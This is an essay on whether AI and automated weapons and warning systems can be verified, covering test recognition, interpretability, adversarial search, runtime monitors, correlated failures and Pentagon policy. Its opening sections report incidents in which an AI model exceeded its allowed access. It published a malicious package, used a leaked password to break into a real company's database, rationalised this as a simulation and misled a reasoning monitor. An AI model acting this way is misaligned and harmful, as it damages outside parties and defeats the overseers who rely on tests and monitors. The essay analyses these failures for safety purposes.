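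The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. They were instructed that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, and it clearly recognised the evidence it saw as real in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model that evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems.

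The researchers then reran the model from the point where it had decided to publish the package, but changed the evidence. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It stopped taking the original route only when it was told outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

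Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also had a short-lived effect. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A different model in these tests recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that moment, only 5.5% of the runs stopped within ten turns, so the model's first decision to stop was weak evidence that it would do so again.

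Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. They kept trying to complete the task. But when the instructions let one model abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Designers of a military agent should probably give it the same option.

An agent that plans a series of actions could make this mistake, but a radar classifier could not, because it doesn't reason about whether its work is an exercise. In a reversal of the 1979 false alarm, a military agent could receive data from a real crisis, conclude that it was an exercise, and ignore an attack or give an order that it treated as harmless. The incidents do not show how likely this is, because Anthropic had asked the models to break into computers and had removed the usual safeguards.

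### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results say little about how it will behave in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by design. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A trained model can acquire a similar difference without anyone intending it. Suppose a model makes no mistakes when it recognises a test, recognises 99% of tests, and makes a mistake in 10% of the situations that it treats as real:

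- failure rate in tests = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- failure rate in use = 10%

The model performs a hundred times worse in use than in testing, and more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of its performance under test conditions.

Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, report signs that models may behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to these suspicions, the model sometimes behaved worse. Its good behaviour in the audit may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test.

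Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, which makes the results still harder to interpret. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic recreated the main scenario in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The simulation does not show whether they would be much safer in a real environment or would mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

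System cards had already recorded milder versions of the problem. In one business test, a model justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed anything as severe as the incidents. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

This problem is especially bad for nuclear forces. Every launch order a model received in training and testing would be part of an exercise, so a model that classified every order as an exercise would be correct until the first real one. Engineers could make exercises more realistic by using recorded sensor data and the same equipment, but they would also need to show that the model could not distinguish them from real operations. A navy can test a ship's gun more realistically by firing real missiles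 at an unmanned target.

### Looking inside

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its answers. In principle it could address the problem of models recognising tests, because the internal activity might show when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally. Anthropic tried this on the 2026 incidents with two tools. One translates internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word.

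Claude Mythos 5 wrote at 234 steps that its environment was simulated. At 44 of those steps (19%), the first tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The second tool found activity associated with words like "probably" in 11.6% of the relevant places, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest that the model was less certain than it claimed. However, the first tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

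A third result may have an innocent explanation. In 4% of the model's answers to questions about possible harm, the first tool described the model as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

Models also write out their reasoning, which Anthropic's researchers trust more than the newer tools because they have more experience with it. But written reasoning can still be misleading. In July, the company said that Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation, largely because Claude kept writing that it was. By September, the company had concluded that this claim was too strong. The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

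Interpretability can therefore lead investigators to suspect a reason for a model's action, and they can test that suspicion by changing the evidence and running the model again. It cannot yet confirm the reason, and it is even further from showing that a model has no hidden reason to act badly. Specialists with full access to the model spent weeks on a few incidents and still found no single root cause, so an officer with three minutes to judge a warning could not rely on interpretability.

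### An enemy who looks for the worst case

An average failure rate does not describe the risk from an enemy, who can search for a rare failure and then use it every time. Suppose a computer misjudges one input in a million, and an enemy has captured a copy and can try inputs on it at random:

- probability of finding a failure in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*k*

If a computer fails on one input in a million, an enemy who tries three million random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At ten tries a second, this takes about three and a half days. The computer's owner would also need three million tests, all successful, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A skilled enemy would not search at random and might need far fewer tries.

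There are several ways to exploit a weakness, and ordinary tests can miss all of them.

| Method | What the enemy changes | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | The appearance of a real object | Random variations rarely resemble a deliberate disguise |
| Spoofed sensors | The signals that a sensor receives | The computer processes false data correctly |
| Tampered training data | The examples from which the model learns | The model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears |
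| Compromised networks | Messages, software or records | Testers examine a clean copy of the system |

Measurements that are hard to fake offer some protection. An enemy can easily repaint a truck but cannot make a missile hover without delaying its arrival. Using several kinds of sensor also helps, provided that one intruder cannot gain access to them all. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, a double alarm had about an even chance of being real. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an intruder falsely triggered both sensors, the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 1%.

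Someone attacking a nuclear command network could do great harm without launching a missile. False warnings could make leaders believe they were under attack, and blocked or altered messages could keep a genuine order from arriving. An enemy planning a first strike would probably prefer to block messages, while a third party hoping to start a war might prefer a false warning. If leaders only suspected an intrusion, that could still make them distrust a true warning or fear losing control of their forces. Keeping people in charge does not remove these dangers, because people depend on the same network, but an officer can at least telephone a radar station to check a warning.

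AI makes it easier to find the software flaws that such an attack would need. In the 2026 incidents, single models worked for about 10 to 34 hours without human help and got into real systems that nobody had set up for them to attack. The same ability helps defenders, who can search their own code before attackers do. Defenders have an advantage when the program is small, they have all of its code, and they can repair it quickly. They lose much of that advantage if every repair to an old command system needs months of testing, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

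Isolation from the internet is a good defence, but someone has to verify it. Anthropic and its partner believed their test environment was isolated. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. A military network would presumably have stricter controls, but its owners should check for connections instead of assuming from the design that there are none.

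### Advances that would justify more trust

A model would first need to reliably recognise unfamiliar situations and decline to act on them. Researchers could test this by removing one category of false alarm, such as reflected sunlight, from the training data and checking whether the model treats it as unfamiliar. They could then repeat the test with every other known category. A model that passed would still have to refuse ordinary cases only rarely, or it would leave a ship undefended. Nuclear warning has so few known categories of false alarm that passing every test would be only modest evidence that the model would recognise a new one.

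Weapons would also need a limit on failures for every input an enemy could realistically produce, not just for an average input. Proofs can supply such limits for small changes to a picture, but real disguises make larger changes. It might be better to define what an enemy could physically alter, and at what cost, and then prove or test that the system stays within the limit under those alterations. This seems achievable for a gun that relies on a target's speed and height, but much harder for a launch computer whose sources of information an enemy might control.

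Finally, developers would need to check what a model is trying to achieve, including when it thinks nobody is watching. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Training can help. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. That version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

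But a lower score in a simulation has the same weakness as a score on any other test that a model might recognise. To test whether interpretability can do better, researchers could train many models with different hidden goals, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask independent auditors to identify them. A government could then compare the auditors' rate of missed goals with its safety limit. That rate would apply only to the kinds of goal that researchers had managed to plant, so they would also need evidence that goals which arise by accident are no harder to find.

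## Can the harm be contained when the system fails?

A trained model may fail in a situation nobody tested, so engineers also try to limit the harm a failure can do. This is easiest when the system has a safe state, a condition it can reach quickly and stay in without hurting anyone. A reactor can shut down and a gun can stop firing, but some lethal systems have no safe state.

| System | Safest state available after a fault | Danger that remains |
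|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Control rods in, core cooled | The fuel stays hot and can melt if cooling fails |
| Aircraft close to the ground | Wings level, climbing | The aircraft may be too slow to climb |
| Ship's gun | Not firing | A missile may hit the ship |
| Circling munition | Crashed in empty country | Someone has to notice the fault before it attacks |
| Ballistic missile in flight | None | The warhead explodes over its target |

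Even a reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down. At first, the fuel still gives off 6 or 7% of the heat it produced at full power, which is about 200 megawatts in a large plant. The control rods went in as intended at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, but fuel melted at both plants because the cooling failed.

Whether it is safer for a ship's gun to fire or hold fire depends on whether a missile is coming, and a faulty computer may be wrong about that.

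Test missiles carry explosives so that safety officers can destroy them if they go off course. Deployed American nuclear missiles do not, partly because an enemy who stole the signal could destroy an entire retaliatory strike in flight. A destruct signal would still be valuable after a launch caused by a false alarm, since the country that launched would have most of the missiles' half-hour flight to discover the mistake. But the other side would see the missiles coming and might retaliate before they were destroyed.

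### A simple controller behind a complicated one

A controller can be too complicated to verify and still be fairly safe to use if something simpler can override it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not change any item, then run a quick check that the items are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

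An aircraft's computer usually can't check whether a command is correct, but it can check whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. The Simplex design does this with a complex controller, a simple backup controller and a runtime monitor, a separately checked component that can override the complex controller:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which the command would leave the system.
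3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the backup takes over.

The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its backup used rules from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for decades.

The monitor has to act before the danger is unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but certainly will. If its brakes can take 8 metres per second off its speed every second:

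- stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 44.7² ÷ 16 ≈ 125 metres

A monitor that waited until the car was 100 metres from the wall would be useless.

The F-16's collision avoidance system, which has saved at least a dozen pilots, is a monitor of this kind, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains how the system determines when to take over. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It also scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, divides it into strips, and keeps the highest point in each. If the predicted path touches any of those points, the system pulls the aircraft up. It returns control to the pilot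 once the aircraft will clear the ground.

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes one second and the pull-up takes about another 140 metres, the recovery has to begin at least 240 metres above the ground. It should not begin much earlier, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could recover. In this dive, that means below about 390 metres, which leaves the system 150 metres to act.

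The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense if, as one pilot predicted, a single false pull-up would make pilots switch the system off, because it then couldn't save anyone. If a part the system depends on fails, the system becomes inactive and the pilot is no worse off than without it.

A monitor is also easier to test than the controller it watches. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in about 141 hours of test flights, or roughly one every five minutes. Engineers can later replace the complex controller without verifying the monitor again.

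Sha sets three conditions for relying on the simple part. It must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, always run in time, and work despite every fault its designers planned for. A broken sensor that gives both controllers false readings could make this protection fail.

This design only partly suits weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes C-RAM, which protects American bases by shooting down rockets and mortar shells. It automatically marks "do not engage" sectors around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms each target. The sectors protect only aircraft that the system has identified as friendly. An F-16's computer can use a map of the ground, but no equivalent map shows which radar contacts are hostile. A gun also has no backup action that is always safe, whereas pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft about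 to crash.

### Limits the computer cannot change

Some safeguards work without judging the situation. Patient-controlled morphine pumps in hospitals limit the total dose, however often the patient presses the button. Warships have cutouts that stop a gun from firing while its barrel points at the ship's own structure.

The barrier against stray electricity in a modern American nuclear warhead is a more elaborate interlock. It typically has two switches, called strong links. One needs a signal that represents a human decision to use the weapon, and the other needs a signal produced by the conditions of flight. Each signal is a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, and a single wrong pulse locks the switch:

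- chance that random pulses open one switch = 1 ÷ 2²⁴ ≈ 1 in 17 million

This protects very well against a fire or a short circuit, but it doesn't protect against a launch computer that has the correct signal and sends it because of a false alarm. To contain that computer, a state would have to keep part of the code somewhere else, for instance with an officer. The officer would then be approving the launch, so the computer would no longer have autonomous control.

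For smaller weapons, commanders can limit the place, the time, the type of target and the number of shots. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before anyone can correct it, and compares two weapons that both home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Suppose, for illustration, that both carry the same sensor and software and mistake something harmless for a hostile radar once in 100 hours of searching:

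- chance of a mistake by one HARM = 0.075 ÷ 100 ≈ 1 in 1,300
- chance of a mistake by one Harpy = 2.5 ÷ 100 = 1 in 40

The Harpy is about 33 times as likely to attack the wrong thing, simply because it searches for longer. Each weapon can hit only one target, but a reusable drone with six missiles could make the same mistake six times. An army should also limit how many Harpies are in the air at once, because 200 with the same fault could attack 200 wrong targets.

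People can sometimes stop a weapon after launching it. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon towards a reported radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clear and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, a crew member diverted the weapon into an empty field. Doing so required a working radio link and somebody watching the picture. Armed forces often want autonomous weapons because an enemy may jam that link. A designer could make a weapon abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could stop it by jamming the link.

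### When two safeguards fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard when one is not reliable enough. Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 10,000 times that the reactor needs it. If the failures are independent:

- probability that both fail = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other:

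- probability that both fail ≈ (0.05 × 0.0001) + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

The shared causes make a double failure 500 times as likely. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared part from 5% to 1% would help much more, lowering the probability of a double failure to about one in a million.

Fukushima had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls, and a tsunami more than 40 feet high knocked out 12 of them. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had also cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Physical separation reduces the risk that a single event will disable several systems. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* notes that Canadian nuclear regulation requires reactors' safety systems to be completely separate from their control systems and as isolated as possible from each other.

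Identical copies of a program share every design fault, even when they run on computers far apart. Engineers can have several people each write a version and use the majority's output, but those versions share faults too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions written by students at two American universities. The program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million.

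Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

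Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, so students made similar mistakes without copying each other. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay in a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, about half the faults involved more than one version.

Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while three randomly chosen versions deciding by majority would have failed on about 37, even if any two failures on the same test would defeat the vote. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently.

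Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged in the original paper that the programs were short and that other applications might give different results. The use of students is also a reasonable concern, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Later work by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that small differences in programmers' working environments would do little to prevent shared failures.

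AI has made this old method cheap again, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people now use language models to write many versions of the same program. Those versions may be less independent than the students' were, because one model can write them all. The same problem affects a weapon that uses several AI models to identify a target. Suppose each of three models is wrong 2% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, so adding two models only halves the error rate. Models from competing companies are trained on much of the same public text and many of the same pictures. Most of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed on the same version of one easy question.

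### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

Satellites and radars should check each other better than two similar programs would, because sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from a satellite without affecting a radar. But if each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and 5% of those alarms have a shared cause, both will give false alarms on the same day about once in 55 years. If their false alarms were independent, this would happen about once in 2,700 years.

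The shared cause can lie outside the sensors. Simulated data triggered the NORAD alarm of 1979, and a faulty chip in the communications equipment caused the alarms of 1980. If two good sensors report through one computer, a fault in that computer can corrupt both reports, so an officer can't treat them as fully independent evidence. The sensors should therefore have separate power, software and communications all the way to whoever decides.

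Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack also makes failure to act more likely. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, the pair will fail to confirm 19%. Radars usually detect a missile minutes after satellites do, because it first has to rise above the horizon. An enemy might also destroy the radars first. Planners could treat the loss of a radar as evidence of an attack, but then an accident that disabled a radar might look like an attack.

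A B-52 that crashed in Greenland in January 1968 had been circling near the early-warning radar at Thule as an extra safeguard. If the base fell silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that if one of the bomber's hydrogen bombs had exploded near the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber. That could have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm or rule out.

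### Accidents from parts that work together badly

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had planned for the combination.

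Scharre finds a similar pattern in the Patriot's second shooting of a friendly aircraft in 2003. After the first, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Then interference, probably from radars in an unusual arrangement, made a false missile track appear on a battery's screen. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready in case the crew needed to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so switching it to ready made it fire, killing the pilot of an F/A-18.

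Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin were more optimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous and complicated work with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier's deck, crews practise constantly and check each other's work, and anyone of any rank can stop flight operations if they see something wrong. Perrow's theory is also hard to test. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not whether to expect one in ten years or ten thousand, so a long safe record does not contradict it.

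Sagan compared the two views with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. The Berkeley findings are good evidence about work that people do every day and can interrupt. Carrier crews learn from thousands of landings, but no crew has experience of nuclear war. If a computer acts before anyone on the deck can object, it also removes much of what made those organisations safe.

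For Scharre, this is the main reason to keep a person involved even though people make mistakes. Human approval did not prevent the Patriot's errors, but crews could stop firing after each one, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have continued until it ran out of missiles. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while thousands of copies of one program will make the same mistake. This last argument is a little too generous to people, since the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same computer. The argument that crews can stop firing is stronger, because it is much easier to notice that a friendly aircraft has just crashed than to recognise it on a screen beforehand.

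### Automatic systems that react to each other

Two systems can cause harm together even if both work as intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to set the price of the same textbook about flies. One program always charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price. The other always charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Both rules were sensible alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round:

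- change per round = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real price reached $23.7 million. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice. If two weapons each responded to the other's move with a slightly stronger one once a second, they would complete 52 rounds in less than a minute.

The stock market had a faster accident on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said the alleged manipulation had helped create the conditions for the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to several causes acting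 together. Automatic trading made the crash worse, whether or not it started it.

A five-second pause in trading one important futures contract helped to end the fall. Regulators later introduced more of these "circuit breakers", which stop trading when a price moves too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times. Markets can do this because an exchange has authority over everyone trading on it. Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in a war. Each side could build a pause into its own weapons, but a side that paused alone might be destroyed while it waited.

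Interactions between friendly forces are easier to control, although they have already gone wrong. The day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, another battery's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but no one was killed. If both sides had been using automatic weapons, they could have killed their own allies even if each weapon had aimed and reacted correctly. Armed forces can look for such interactions by testing their own systems against each other, but they cannot test them against an enemy's latest software.

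### Better monitors and measured independence

A better monitor would assess the situation as well as the action. Most existing monitors check something physical, such as whether a car will hit an obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that also checks whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor for a ship's gun might detect that a supposed missile had taken off from a civilian airport, or that the gun had fired five times in an hour in peaceful waters.

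Such a monitor needs much more information than one that calculates a stopping distance, and may become as hard to verify as the computer it checks. It would be safer to give it a few simple rules and only the power to refer a decision to an officer. Engineers could test it by introducing faults on purpose, as in the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, where runtime monitors detected injected faults. For a gun, they would also need to count how often the monitor delayed a shot at a real missile.

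Designers should measure the independence of safeguards instead of assuming it. For the two reactor channels, testers could wait for one channel to fail and check whether the other failed too. By the zero-failure rule, if one channel failed 60 times and the other never failed with it, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the channel's failures are shared. At one failure in 10,000 demands, this would take about 600,000 simulated demands, which is practical. But for shared failures to be about as rare as both channels failing independently on the same demand, no more than one in 10,000 of the channel's failures could be shared. Demonstrating that would take 300 million demands, as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

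Real rocket launches could provide some initial evidence of whether the satellites and radars in nuclear warning systems make the same errors. Countries launch several hundred rockets into space in a typical year, and both kinds of sensor can observe many of them. If both could see 300 launches a year and the satellites misjudged one in a hundred, there would be three errors a year to compare with the radar's results, so collecting 60 would take 20 years. Even then, the comparison would cover only ordinary launches, not an enemy's attempt to deceive both sensors at once.

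## Do today's rules demand this evidence?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a lot of testing but sets no maximum failure rate. "Rigorous" checks and "realistic" trials must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator before continuing. Developers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, test changes to the software, and watch for changes in the conditions of use.

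These requirements are sensible, and the last one directly addresses distribution shift. But officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. By the zero-failure rule, 300 consecutive successes show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails at most once in 100 trials, and 30,000 show that it fails at most once in 10,000. A reviewer could accept either result without breaking the directive. Testing must be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack, and the Pentagon's research chief is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Stricter limits may therefore exist for particular weapons, but the directive contains none.

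Some of the missing detail is in Military Standard 882E, which the directive tells developers to follow. Engineers using this standard rate each possible accident by its severity and probability. A fatal accident is in the most severe category, and it counts as "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million over the life of the item. A sufficiently senior official can accept a higher risk. Engineers don't estimate a probability for software. They analyze and test it more when it has more control, much as aircraft manufacturers do under development assurance.

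### Who has to approve a weapon

Pentagon policy requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon might use force. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision kept this phrase from the 2012 version. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Two years later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) was still correcting people who thought American policy required a human in the loop.

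Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check the legal review, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the test plans, then later the test results. They also check that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour. If developers substantially change the algorithms, targets or intended environment, the weapon needs a new review.

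The exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and occupied bases also covers those that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator, or that use only non-lethal methods, such as jamming, against equipment, are also exempt. All of these weapons must still be tested. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, like the Maven program that American forces used in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

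The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing, in "cases of urgent military need". Outsiders can't tell how often the deputy secretary does this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told reporters the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### What a regulator that can refuse looks like

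An American airliner can't carry passengers until the aviation regulator, the FAA, has certified its design. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and the FAA can refuse the certificate or ground the aircraft later. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

The same case also shows why we shouldn't expect too much from a regulator. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, and had missed the danger of a flight-control program that could act on a single faulty sensor. But once the danger was clear, an authority outside the company could keep every 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had fixed the problem.

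The Pentagon buys and uses its weapons, and it also decides whether they are safe enough. The closest thing it has to an independent examiner is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary but cannot veto a weapon. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

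Some of the difference is reasonable, because armed forces can't publish a weapon's weaknesses and may need the weapon before testing is complete. But inspectors from outside the chain of command, with security clearances, could still examine the evidence in private, and the public could know that they had the power to refuse approval.

### A rewrite in ninety days

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this would be a demanding standard, because ordinary testing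 reveals least about performance outside those conditions. The order also gives officials 120 days to write standard methods of testing AI for national security, but sets no failure rate.

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, feared that the update would weaken the old safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the letter's further argument that an ally might close its bases to American forces if an American weapon killed its soldiers or civilians,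 so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them. An average failure rate would not measure this risk.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, finished in June, would put much of the existing policy into law, including the review process, and set criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This last proposal may be the most useful, because engineers need such a record to measure failure rates and find out what their simulators leave out.

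The bill also encourages the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons. Liang considered its path through Congress uncertain. The House version leaves more up to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

### Is delay the greater risk?

In a speech in January, Hegseth argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He has applied the same idea to defences against drones. In September he told officials to treat delays in approving them as an operational risk, and he listed safety reviews among the bottlenecks, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s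 counter-drone pursuits* (2026). By November, officers whose requests were delayed or refused had to record a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

It is right to count the cost of delay. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran in 1991 one day after a Scud had killed 28 people there. But whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the test is to find something. Take the illustrative warship whose crew's decisions lead to 70 deaths a year. A good computer would reduce this to 20, while a bad one, which ignores too many missiles, would raise it to about 180. Suppose that a three-month test can tell which kind the navy has, and that otherwise nobody would find out for a year. If *q* is the chance that the computer is bad:

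- deaths in the first year without the test = 20 × (1 − *q*) + 180 × *q*
- deaths in the first year with the test = 32.5 × (1 − *q*) + 70 × *q*

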